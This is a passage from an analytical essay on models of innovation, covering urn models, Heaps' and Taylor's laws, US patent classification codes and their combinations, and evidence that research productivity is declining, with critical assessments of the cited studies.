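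If ν and ρ are equal, the share D/t falls, but very slowly. With z = D/t, the equation is roughly t × dz/dt = −z²(ν + 1)/ν. Its solution falls as 1/log t, so D grows as t/log t.

In the example above, ν/ρ is 1/2, so 100 times as many draws yield 10 times as many novelties. With three starting colours, the equation has the exact solution t = D + (5/6)D².

| Draws | Distinct colours | Chance that the next draw is new |
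|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 10,000 | 109 | 1 in 183 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,095 | 1 in 1,826 |

### At most one novelty per draw

Each draw produces at most one novelty, however large the adjacent possible becomes, so D can never exceed t. But in the TAP equation, a single period can produce billions of new items.

The limit holds even if the adjacent possible grows combinatorially. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Time-Dependent Urn Models reproduce the full spectrum of novelties discovery*, argue that a constant ν is a poor assumption for technology, since a new invention can combine with everything that already exists. They cite the TAP equation as a similar idea, and let ν change as a power of D and ρ as a power of t. Suppose ρ stays constant and ν grows in proportion to D, like the number of pairs a new item can form with existing ones. The number of balls in undrawn colours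 then grows as D², while each draw adds only ρ balls in a colour already drawn. New colours may be rare for a long time, but eventually the balls in undrawn colours outnumber all the others and nearly every draw is new. The curve of D against t has a plateau and a takeoff, but after the takeoff it is a straight line.

If ν stays constant while the reinforcement ρ grows in proportion to t, the chance of novelty falls so fast that new colours eventually stop appearing, although the urn still contains many that nobody has drawn.

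An explosion would require the draws to speed up. The variable t counts draws, not years, and the number of draws per year is the urn's testing capacity. Suppose this capacity is proportional to D^q, where D is the number of known items, because known items help people make more attempts. With ν below ρ, t then grows at a rate proportional to t^(qν/ρ) and reaches infinity in finite time only if qν/ρ is greater than 1. In the example with ν/ρ = 1/2, capacity would have to rise faster than the square of the number of known items. If it rose only in proportion to that number, novelties would arrive at a constant rate per year.

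### Heaps', Zipf's and Taylor's laws

Researchers usually judge urn models by three statistical regularities, two of which are Heaps' law and Zipf's law. Heaps' law holds that the number of distinct elements in a sequence grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1, so a book twice as long has fewer than twice as many distinct words. Zipf's law holds that when elements are ranked from most to least common, their frequency falls as a power of rank. In the strict form, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. When ν is below ρ, the urn produces both laws, with exponents ν/ρ for Heaps' law and ρ/ν for the rarer elements in Zipf's law.

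Tria and colleagues compared the urn with four records of human activity: English books, listening histories from the music site Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia, and the tags that users of the site Delicious attached to their bookmarks.

| Record | What they counted | Heaps exponent | Growth in distinct items when the record gets ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | words | 0.45 | 2.8-fold |
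| Last.fm | songs | 0.68 | 4.8-fold |
| Last.fm | artists | 0.56 | 3.6-fold |
| Wikipedia | pages edited | 0.77 | 5.9-fold |
| Delicious | tags | 0.78 | 6.0-fold |

The urn can match any exponent between 0 and 1 with a suitable choice of ν/ρ, so these fits are a weak test of the model. The exponents also depend on what counts as a distinct item. Tria and colleagues treated each grammatical form as a separate word. Counted this way, the Greek *Odyssey* has 17,506 distinct words in a text of 86,868 and an exponent of 0.70, while Samuel Butler's English prose translation has 6,363 in 131,444 and an exponent of 0.50.

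Most of these novelties are new only to a reader, a listener or the record. Loreto and colleagues acknowledge that writers very rarely coin words and mostly choose from an existing language. A word that first appears on page 200 of a novel was usually available to the writer from the start.

Taylor's law, which comes from ecology, relates the standard deviation of D across sequences of the same length to its mean. If novelties arrived independently, the standard deviation would grow as the square root of the mean. It would be about 10 for a mean of 100 and about 100 for a mean of 10,000, so long sequences would differ less, relative to the mean, than short ones. Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Taylor's law in innovation processes*, show that in the urn with ν below ρ, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. A sequence that by chance has a few extra novelties early on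 gains more undrawn colours in its urn, and later draws never average out the resulting lead. For a slightly altered urn with the numbers used above (N₀ = 3, ν = 2, ρ = 4), their formulas give a standard deviation of about 46 percent of the mean, however long the sequence gets.

They found this proportional relation in Delicious tags and Twitter hashtags. In books and Last.fm histories, however, the standard deviation grew faster than the mean, which the plain urn can't explain. They could reproduce this faster growth by giving each sequence its own value of ν, or by making related colours more likely to follow one another.

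### Do related novelties come together?

None of the three laws is direct evidence that one novelty leads to another, so Tria and colleagues also tested whether related novelties cluster in time. They grouped songs by artist, and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. They kept only the first time each user played a song or edited a page, so that repeated plays of a favourite would not count as a cluster.

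One test of whether related novelties come together measures how evenly an artist's appearances are spread through a sequence. For an artist who appears four times, the test divides the sequence from the first appearance onwards into four equal parts and counts the appearances in each. The entropy calculated from these counts is 1 if the appearances are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall in one part. Counts of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 0.75. The real sequences had lower entropy than randomly shuffled copies and more short gaps between related events, so related novelties do tend to come together.

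The plain urn doesn't have this property, because colours that have just entered are no more likely to come up than other undrawn ones. Tria and colleagues therefore gave colours that enter together a common label, and reduced the weight of all balls unrelated to the last draw. When that weight was set to 0.3, the urn reproduced the clustering.

The test supports the idea that one novelty leads people to related ones, but it doesn't show that the set of possibilities grew. Someone who plays through a fixed record collection, one album at a time, would produce the same clusters. Tria and colleagues suspect something like this in three individual listeners, whose entropy dips at around ten songs, about the length of an album. They also note that their data include only what people did, not what they could have done.

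### New pairs of familiar things

Someone can also create something new by combining two familiar things. In *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023) count each time two or three elements appear next to each other for the first time. The six words of "One ring to rule them all" form five such pairs, starting with "one ring" and "ring to".

In data from 890 Last.fm listeners, about 19,600 books, and the titles of articles in 19,000 scientific journals, new pairs and triples also followed Heaps' law, with higher exponents than single elements. Two listeners who discovered songs at the same pace could differ widely in how often they played familiar songs in a new order. The plain urn can't produce such differences. Its exponent for pairs is only slightly higher than for single colours, and the gap disappears in long sequences.

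Di Bona and colleagues replaced the urn with a walker on a network whose nodes are items and whose links are possible steps between them. Each use of a link makes the walker more likely to use it again. The first visit to a node adds new nodes, as in the urn, and the first use of a link also adds links to nodes the walker already knows. They compare this to the first phone with a camera, which suggested adding a music player and satellite navigation. The model came close to the exponents for single elements and pairs in nearly all the sequences. But they tuned two parameters to match two exponents for each sequence, so the fit mainly shows that the model can produce exponents in the right range. They did not try to reproduce the exponents for triples.

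D items can form at most D² ordered pairs, so the exponent for pairs can't be more than twice the exponent for items. Language seems to come close to this limit. In *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics*, Bellina and Servedio (2025) find that vocabulary grows roughly as the square root of the amount of text, while the number of distinct word pairs grows almost in proportion to it. They attribute this to limited memory, which leads people to combine words they know instead of learning new ones. Whether a combination counts as a new pair or a new word seems to depend partly on spelling, since "water bottle" is two familiar words in English and one longer word, *Wasserflasche*, in German.

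These pairs are combinations in a much weaker sense than those in the TAP equation, where a combination counts only if it yields a new item. "Ring to" counts as a novelty here, although it is useless by itself. Each new element adds only one pair to the sequence, so the number of new pairs can't explode either.

### Runs of novelties and runs of repeats

A harder test of the urn model uses the order of novelties and repeats. In *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025) measured how many novelties, or how many repeats, occur in a row. They call these runs avalanches, which are unrelated to the collapses of obsolete circuits in Arthur and Polak's program. They first fitted the urn model to the growth of D, then used the same parameter values to predict the lengths of the runs, so the prediction could have been wrong.

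They used a version of the urn that adds fewer copies when a colour is new, so that every draw adds the same number of balls. Its growth curve is

D(t) = (N₀/ν) × [(1 + ρt/N₀)^(ν/ρ) − 1].

Multiplying N₀, ν and ρ all by ten leaves the curve unchanged. Fitting it to data can therefore show only how strong triggering is relative to reinforcement, not how many new possibilities a novelty opens.

The predictions matched the runs of repeats on Twitter and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On Last.fm, long runs of repeats were slightly more common than predicted. In the collections of books and Wikipedia pages they were far more common, even though the urn fitted the growth of vocabulary. Santoro and colleagues suspected that joining many separate texts into one sequence caused the long runs. When they simulated a separate urn for each book or page and joined the results, the long runs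 appeared. The excess of short runs in books remained unexplained.

Runs of novelties were short in all seven data sets, while the waits between novelties ranged from a single repeat to many thousands.

### The same laws without triggering

Heaps' law can arise even when the possibilities never expand. In sampling from a fixed list with a few common items and very many rare ones, the common items tend to come up first, and new ones then appear ever more slowly. Such sampling gives too little variation between sequences to satisfy Taylor's law, but *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden differences between the sequences supply the missing variation. If half of all books gain distinct words 20 percent faster than average and half 20 percent more slowly, the standard deviation of the number of distinct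 words is at least 20 percent of the mean at every length. In the urn, too, the standard deviation stays above a fixed share of the mean.

Mazzolini and colleagues found the same two laws in books, Wikipedia articles, bacterial genomes and 7,137 LEGO sets. In the LEGO sets, the number of kinds of brick grows as the total number of bricks raised to a power of about 0.53. This growth doesn't require one kind of brick to open the way to another, because designers choose from a catalogue and a castle needs different bricks from a racing car.

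Books that have used more distinct words so far also introduce more new ones in the next hundred words. Triggering would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the size of writers' vocabularies, even if no word ever led to another. Mazzolini and colleagues conclude that such hidden differences cannot be distinguished from triggering using only the average growth of D, its variation and the chance of a new element.

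In the urn that Santoro and colleagues fitted, the probability of any sequence of colours depends only on how often each colour occurs, not on the order. By a standard theorem in probability, one could therefore get the same sequences, with the same probabilities, by sampling from a fixed, infinitely long list of colours whose popularities were chosen at random beforehand. Even a perfect fit of this urn couldn't show whether the adjacent possible had expanded or people had gradually found what was there all along.

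### What the urn leaves out

Tria and colleagues put recombination into what they call a "black box". New colours enter the urn when a colour is drawn for the first time, regardless of which other colours are there to combine with it. Every novelty also opens the same number of possibilities, so the transistor would open no more than a minor variation on an existing product.

The urn also has no useless colours, and drawing a new colour takes no more effort than drawing an old one. When ν is below ρ, new colours become rarer only because repeats crowd them out. Inventions could show the same decline because each one takes more work, and counting novelties per attempt would not distinguish the two causes.

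## What patent records show about invention by combination

Unlike the urn models, patent records show some of what goes into each novelty. Examiners give an invention a technology code for each technical function that makes it new, so a patent with three codes can be treated as a combination of three functions. The American records begin in 1790 and covered more than eight million patents by 2010.

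### How examiners assign codes

A US technology code has two parts, a class for the general field and a subclass for the particular function. For example, code 505/160 belongs to class 505, superconductor technology, and covers measuring or testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. There were 474 classes and about 161,000 codes when Youn, Strumsky and colleagues analysed the records for *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015). Most codes classify an invention by its function, regardless of the industry that uses it. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) mentions a subclass for dispensing liquids that contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser.

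A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making or using. *Classification in USPC*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, requires classification codes for everything the claims cover. The examiner designates one of these as the original classification and may add discretionary codes for other useful content. Every patent has at least one code, and there is no upper limit.

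A patent's codes do not necessarily cover every part of the invention. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a way of controlling a machine in flight, so its codes need not include one for the engine. A machine with thousands of parts may have a single code if only one of its functions is new.

Sometimes no existing code fits an invention, and the Patent Office adds one. *The Classification of Patents*, an early Patent Office guide, told examiners to watch for parts of inventions that deserved recognition of their own. When the office adds a code, it also attaches it to older patents with the same function. For example, it created a class for nanotechnology in 2004, and the earliest patent now in that class dates from 1975. Examiners also split, merge and abolish codes. In January 2010, they moved the patents in one large group of database subclasses into a new set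 (USPTO, *Classification Order 1893*, 2010). Lafond and Kim found that 40 percent of patents granted in 1976 are now in a different main class.

This constant revision lets researchers describe two centuries of invention with the current set of codes, but it also means that a patent from 1850 may carry a code that nobody thought of until 1950.

### Patents, codes and combinations

Youn and colleagues use five imaginary patents to explain what they count. The letters stand for codes.

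| Year | Patent | Codes | New codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | B | yes |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | none | no |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | none | yes |

There are five patents, five codes and four combinations: A, AB, CDE and E. Patent 3 is new enough to deserve a patent, but it uses the same functions as patent 2. Patent 5 doesn't combine anything, but it counts as a new combination because no earlier patent had E as its only code. Counting single codes as combinations makes little difference to the totals, since they can account for at most 161,000 of roughly five million combinations.

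In the patent records from 1790 to 2010, 77 percent of patents have two or more codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, but that share has fallen to about 12 percent. Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially and at a similar pace until about 1870. New codes then became much rarer, while combinations kept growing about as fast as patents. Youn and colleagues found that about 60 percent of patents introduce a new combination, a share that has been steady for nearly the whole period. The other 40 percent reuse a combination from an earlier patent.

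These results support the view that inventors mostly recombine known functions. If most inventions had required a new function, the number of codes would have kept pace with the number of patents. The triggering urn can produce both patterns. With ν = 4 and ρ = 1, three in five draws are new, as with combinations. When ν is below ρ, new draws become increasingly rare, as with codes.

The high rate of reuse also shows that inventors don't pick combinations at random. About 161,000 codes can form 13 billion pairs, so eight million random picks would rarely repeat a pair.

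Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class and broad otherwise. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow. The share fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, began to rise around 1970 and has since returned to about half. The rise is surprising because patents now have more codes on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a code from another class. Inventors may be staying closer to their own fields, which would fit other evidence that patents have become less disruptive.

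The measure is crude, however. The patent on recombinant DNA counts as broad although 20 of its 24 codes come from one class. A patent's label can also change when class boundaries do. When the patent office split up its huge organic chemistry class, a patent with codes from two parts of the old class could go from narrow to broad without any change to the invention.

### How much depends on classification

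Youn and colleagues date each code by the oldest patent that carries it, which may be much older than the code itself. Lafond and Kim tested how much this matters for main classes by collecting the lists of classes that examiners used at different times. In those lists, the number of classes grew almost linearly, by about 2.4 a year. When they instead dated today's classes by their oldest patents, most seemed to have appeared in the 19th century, and growth seemed to slow afterwards.

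Lafond and Kim reproduced both patterns with a simple model in which large classes attract more patents and classes sometimes split. When an old class splits, both halves usually contain some old patents, so both seem to date from the 19th century. The records can therefore show a slowdown even if inventors open up new fields as often as before. They didn't count subclasses, so the size of this effect on the 161,000 codes is unknown. But even their historical count of classes falls far behind the number of patents, so the main conclusion about recombination doesn't depend on how researchers date the classes.

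The steady 60 percent is harder to interpret. A patent that introduces a new code also introduces a new combination. According to Youn and colleagues, almost every invention in the first decades of the 19th century represented a new technology, so the share of patents with new combinations must have been close to 100 percent in those decades. Their straight line doesn't show this because it describes running totals, and patents issued before 1870 make up only one or two percent of the final total.

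Since then, new codes have become rarer, which should lower the share of new combinations. But newer patents also carry more codes, so they are less likely to repeat an earlier combination exactly. The share may have stayed near 60 percent because these trends roughly cancelled out. Some of the extra codes may reflect more complex inventions, but others may come from examiners who add discretionary codes more freely. Youn and colleagues suggest that the constant ratio of new to reused combinations could mean that invention has been nearly optimal. That seems doubtful, because the ratio depends on how finely the patent office divides its codes. If researchers counted combinations of the 474 classes, far fewer patents would introduce a new one.

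### Exponential growth without a blow-up

The number of patents grew at its fastest rate in the early 19th century. If patents were the items in a TAP equation, their number should have grown faster than exponentially, so the rate should have risen over time. More than half of all patents date from after 1980, so the total roughly doubled in the last 30 years of the record, growing a little over 2 percent a year. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention because they also depend on laws, fees and business strategy, but they show no sign of an approaching blow-up.

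One possible explanation is that old inventions stop being useful as ingredients, as in the ageing models of Solé and colleagues. The codes, however, hardly seem to age. Youn and colleagues found that 89 percent of them appear on patents filed after 2000, and that 99 percent have never gone unused for more than seven years. This doesn't rule out ageing, because the office abolishes some codes, and those that remain naturally look durable. A general function such as stirring can also stay useful long after every existing stirring machine is obsolete. Patents do tend to cite recent inventions, unlike the pattern seen in codes.

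A shortage of combinations can't be the reason either. Even if all five million combinations in the records were pairs, they would make up only 0.04 percent of the possible pairs, and there are about 700 trillion possible triples. Many possible combinations would be worthless, and Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush. They also suggest that habits, training and markets keep inventors on established paths.

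Each patent can introduce at most one new combination, just as each draw from an urn can produce at most one new colour. The number of combinations therefore can't grow faster than the number of patents, which depends on how many people invent things and choose to patent them. Patents also leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to estimate the success coefficient in the TAP equation.

### Fitting the TAP equation to patents

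Bellina and colleagues apply the TAP equation to these records in a different way. They treat codes as the ingredients and patents as the products, and use the number of codes C in place of time. The number of patents P then grows as

dP/dC = Σ αⁱ C(C, i) ≈ e^(βC), with β = ln(1 + α),

where C(C, i) is the number of combinations of i codes. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. Codes rose roughly linearly with time until about 1980, so patents rise exponentially with time as well. There is no blow-up, even in continuous time.

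This is because the model has no feedback. Patents never add codes, and new codes arrive at a steady pace set outside the model. Bellina and colleagues present the result as a sign of the TAP equation's versatility, but they have removed the feedback that makes its growth explosive.

The fit is a weak test of the model. If one quantity rises exponentially with time and another rises linearly, then the first is an exponential function of the second, even if the two are unrelated. An exponential function of the number of codes would fit any other series that has grown exponentially since 1900 equally well. Bellina and colleagues fit one parameter, β = 0.0000418, and don't compare their model with a rival.

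The same parameter predicts how many codes patents should have, which gives a better test. The model correctly predicts that single-code patents become less common over time, but it makes them far too rare. With 160,586 codes, the equation gives about 821 patents for each new code, and only about seven of these, less than 1 percent, would have a single code. The share in the records is about 12 percent.

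The fit also conflicts with one of Youn and colleagues' dates, so either the fit or the date must be wrong. They say the number of codes reached 150,000 in the late 19th century, which would mean that fewer than 11,000 have appeared since then. If those codes had appeared at a steady pace, patents per year would have risen by only about 60 percent under the fitted equation, but they actually rose roughly tenfold between 1900 and 2010.

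Later data can't settle the matter because the patent office stopped assigning these codes to new utility patents, the main kind, after 2014. Bellina and colleagues' data run to 2020, so in their last few years the number of patents kept growing while the list of codes barely changed.

### Which combinations succeed

The TAP equation gives all combinations of the same size the same chance of success. *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) found that inventions from unfamiliar components and combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness. Fleming measured usefulness by how often later patents cite an invention, as *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) explains. An inventor who tries something unfamiliar will therefore usually do worse than one who refines a known combination, but has a better chance of an exceptional result than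 the lower average alone would imply.

Later work agrees more about the spread of citations than about the average. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) describes a 2016 study in which novel patents also varied more in their citations, but were more likely to be highly cited. That study defined novelty more broadly, including whether an invention drew on new sources of scientific knowledge. Researchers also disagree about how far inventors should look beyond their own field, and *The double-edged sword of recombination* sets out both sides. Staying in a narrow field may lock inventors into familiar ways of thinking, but they may also need deep knowledge of that field to notice where a breakthrough is possible.

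All these studies start from inventions that were good enough to patent, so they compare only degrees of success. An unfamiliar combination is probably less likely to work at all than citations suggest, because inventors never apply to patent the worst failures.

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, asked whether the first year of a new combination reveals how inventors will later reuse it. They followed 201,710 pairs of codes that first appeared together in US patents between 2002 and 2022, and sorted them into types by the shape of their reuse over time. Seven facts available in the first year predicted the type well, scoring 0.914 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. But the calendar year alone scored 0.874, so the other six facts added fairly little. Yousef and colleagues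 attribute the year's predictive power mainly to changes over time in what people patented.

### Predicting new pairs of codes

Predicting which pairs will appear at all is harder. Kauffman doubts that anyone could list future innovations, but a computer can list the pairs of existing codes that no patent has yet combined. If it could also pick out the pairs that inventors will soon use, it would have mapped part of the adjacent possible.

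In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million European patents using about 7,200 codes from the international classification, which is coarser than the American one. They took BERT, a small language model, and added each code to its vocabulary as if it were a word. They trained it on patent titles and abstracts followed by the patents' codes, hiding some words and codes for the model to fill in. The trained model, TechToken, represents each code in a patent as a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Two codes get similar numbers if inventors describe the technologies they stand for in similar ways.

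The prediction is based on this similarity. For every pair of codes that had never appeared together before 2024, Fenoaltea and colleagues compared the two codes' uses in patents from 2019 to 2023 and averaged the closest 1 percent of matches. They then checked which pairs appeared together in patents published in 2024. They counted a pair as a success only if it appeared much more often than expected from how common each code is, because two very common codes may appear together by chance. At most one pair in 20,000 met this standard.

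TechToken scored about 0.94 on AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen successful pair above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 0.5. A version of LLaMA 3.1 trained on patents scored at most 0.86, although it is about 25 times larger. The paper gives both 2005 and 2023 as the last year of TechToken's training data, but either cutoff would exclude the 2024 patents.

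Such a score is less useful than it sounds when successes are this rare. Another of their tests, for 2011 to 2015, had about 1,000 successes among 20 million possible pairs. With an AUC of 0.94, on average 6 percent of the unsuccessful pairs, or about 1.2 million, rank above a successful one. A company couldn't investigate them all, although the top of the list may contain a much higher share of successes than this average suggests.

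*The Language of Innovation* (Tacchella, Napoletano and Pietronero, 2020) tested an earlier version of the method that used only the lists of codes on patents, without the text. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.87, but the best F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that come true with the share of successes found, was only 0.07 to 0.10. An F1 score of 0.10 could mean, for example, that one prediction in ten was right and that the method found one success in ten. Only about 0.25% of the pairs in that test were successes, so getting one prediction in ten right would be about 40 times better than picking pairs at random.

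Tacchella and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which ranked pairs by how many partners the two codes already shared, relative to all their partners. It did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85. Much of the adjacent possible, measured this way, therefore consists of links between fields that are already close. This may also explain why Fenoaltea and colleagues could detect a signal so early. Pairs that first appeared together in 2023 were already more similar than random pairs in 2006, as expected of neighbouring fields, although they also grew more similar over the years.

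The predictions are good evidence that some possible pairs are far more likely to succeed than others, a difference the TAP equation leaves out. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can map inventions in advance, because a pair of codes covers many possible devices and doesn't specify how to build any of them. Fenoaltea and colleagues also leave out combinations of three or more codes, and new combinations within a single code.

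A list of pairs also can't include a function that has no code yet. Tacchella and colleagues point out that a patent office has to file a radically new invention under old categories until inventions of that kind are common enough to get their own. Similarly, in 1906 the Wright brothers had to describe their invention with two old words, "flying" and "machine", as "aircraft" came into use only about a decade later.

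## Evidence that new ideas take more and more research

Patents don't show how much work went into each invention. In the explosive models, a larger stock of items makes the next one arrive sooner, so a fixed number of inventors should achieve more and more. Economists who compare research with its results have mostly found the opposite. They measure research productivity, which is the rate of technical progress divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and the same growth now takes 10,000, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

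### Measuring ideas and effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It usually measures progress as a percentage growth rate. For computer chips, this is growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and for crops it is growth in yield per acre. For the whole economy, it is growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

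They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. For chips, they add up the research spending of more than 35 companies. They count the spending of conglomerates such as IBM in proportion to the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
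|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 years |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 19 years |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 years |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 20 years |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | – |
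| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |

Chip density doubled about every two years throughout the period, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of the period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of about 40. Most of that fall comes from the increase in effort, since growth slowed by a little under half.

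Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they look, but cotton is an exception if research effort includes work on crop protection. The economist Matt Clancy's review of the evidence, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, has a more accurate title because it allows for exceptions.

For drugs, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* counts new approvals instead of measuring percentage growth. This count gives a breakthrough the same weight as a marginal drug. According to the paper's online appendix (2019), approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but then partly recovered, so the total fall was a factor of 5 by 2014. For cancer and heart disease, the paper compares years of life saved with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials, and again finds diminishing gains overall. This measure is looser, because scientists may publish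 more papers without doing more research, and people also live longer when they stop smoking.

The results depend somewhat on the wage used to convert spending into researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average earnings may understate how much the cost of an equally good researcher has risen. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that this cost rose one percentage point a year faster, research productivity for the whole economy fell 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.1, which is still about a twentyfold fall over the whole period. Counting researchers in other rich countries, whose ideas Americans also use, gives a similar or larger decline.

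### The idea production function

Economists often describe the link between research and progress with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers increases progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.

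The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as better microscopes do. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make further progress harder, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × L^λ / A^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. This can happen even when φ is positive and each researcher adds more in absolute terms each year. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If λ = 1 and technology grows at 2 percent a year, research effort has to grow at 1 percent a year when φ = 0.5 and at 6 percent when φ = −2.

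Bloom and colleagues also calculate that each 1 percent of technical progress lowers research productivity by about 3.1 percent in the whole economy but only 0.2 percent in chips. If λ is 1, these numbers equal 1 − φ, so φ is about −2.1 for the economy and 0.8 for chips. Keeping the growth rate constant therefore takes almost nine times as many researchers each time the economy's technology doubles, but only about 15 percent more each time chip density doubles. Research productivity still fell faster per year in chips because chips improved so much faster than the rest of the economy.

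### Should progress be measured in percentages?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. They define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

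Counting transistors reverses the result for chips. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971. It seems odd to call this a decline in productivity, although an extra transistor is worth far less when a chip already has a billion of them.

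Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth matters much less in the other cases. Total factor productivity in the United States a little more than tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the change would reduce the fall in research productivity from about 40-fold to about 12-fold. Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, far too little to explain the roughly 50-fold fall in research productivity for corn seeds. The drug figures don't use percentage growth.

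### Knowledge that wears out

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that growth per unit of research has fallen but dispute what this means. They object that Bloom and colleagues generally treat the effect of research as immediate and permanent. In agriculture, research can take decades to have its full effect, which then fades. For example, pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, so breeders have to develop new varieties just to keep yields from falling.

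The delay alone can't explain the trend. If research effort grows by the same percentage every year, the effort of 20 years ago is always the same fraction of today's, so using the earlier figure gives the same percentage decline per year.

Depreciation of knowledge has a larger effect. Suppose a stock of knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year and researchers add 15 units a year. The stock settles at 100 units, where additions only replace losses, and productivity stops growing even though researchers are as good at finding ideas as before. If research effort instead grows by 4 percent a year, the stock eventually grows by 4 percent a year too. Productivity then grows steadily, while productivity growth per unit of research falls by about 4 percent a year.

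This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't support the explosive models, because a constant amount of research still can't sustain growth. Even without wear, adding 15 units a year to a growing stock would produce ever slower percentage growth. Wear may also be only part of the explanation in agriculture. An essay published by the OECD argues that changes in climate and pests can't easily explain the slowdown in American farming.

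Alston and Pardey also say that Bloom and colleagues measured a stock of research capital for the whole economy when they needed yearly spending. This criticism seems mistaken, because the figures are for gross investment, which is a yearly flow. Alston and Pardey's own measure of research spending gives nearly the same result, a 38-fold fall in research productivity between 1935 and 2005.

### Duplicated work and weaker incentives

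Output per researcher can also fall because researchers repeat one another's work. Akcigit and Liu, cited in the appendix, suggest that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. A company that abandons a compound has little reason to tell its rivals, so they may spend years on it before abandoning it too.

In the idea production function, this means a lower λ. If λ were 0.5, a 23-fold increase in effort would have had the effect of a fivefold increase, and the same US figures would imply a φ of about −0.8 instead of −2.1. Even if the extra researchers had contributed nothing, φ would be only about 0.5, because growth slowed while technology improved. Duplication can therefore explain much of the fall in research productivity, but φ could equal 1 in this equation only if something else had slowed growth, such as worse incentives to put inventions to use.

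Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They examined how research turns into patents separately from how patents turn into growth. Patents per unit of research increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link remained fairly steady. But average firm growth, after accounting for patents, declined.

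If patents measure ideas well, then ideas have not become harder to find, and something else has slowed growth. But the average patent may now represent a smaller idea than it used to, because firms can split an invention into several patents or patent minor variations to block competitors. Either practice would raise the number of patents per unit of research. Incentives also affect the other measures. A firm may spend heavily on research to win customers from a rival, which increases its own sales but adds little to the economy's productivity.

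### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive, meaning less likely to make earlier work seem unnecessary. They measured this with the CD index, which averages scores given to later papers. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. If five later papers cite only the original, two cite both and three cite only its references, the index is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3.

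A paper with no recorded references gets a disruptiveness score of 1 once someone cites it, because it has no references for later papers to cite. Holst and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this accounts for the decline in disruptiveness. If databases are missing the references of many older papers, those papers look disruptive, and the average score falls as record-keeping improves. They looked up 100 papers that their database listed without references, and 93 of them had some.

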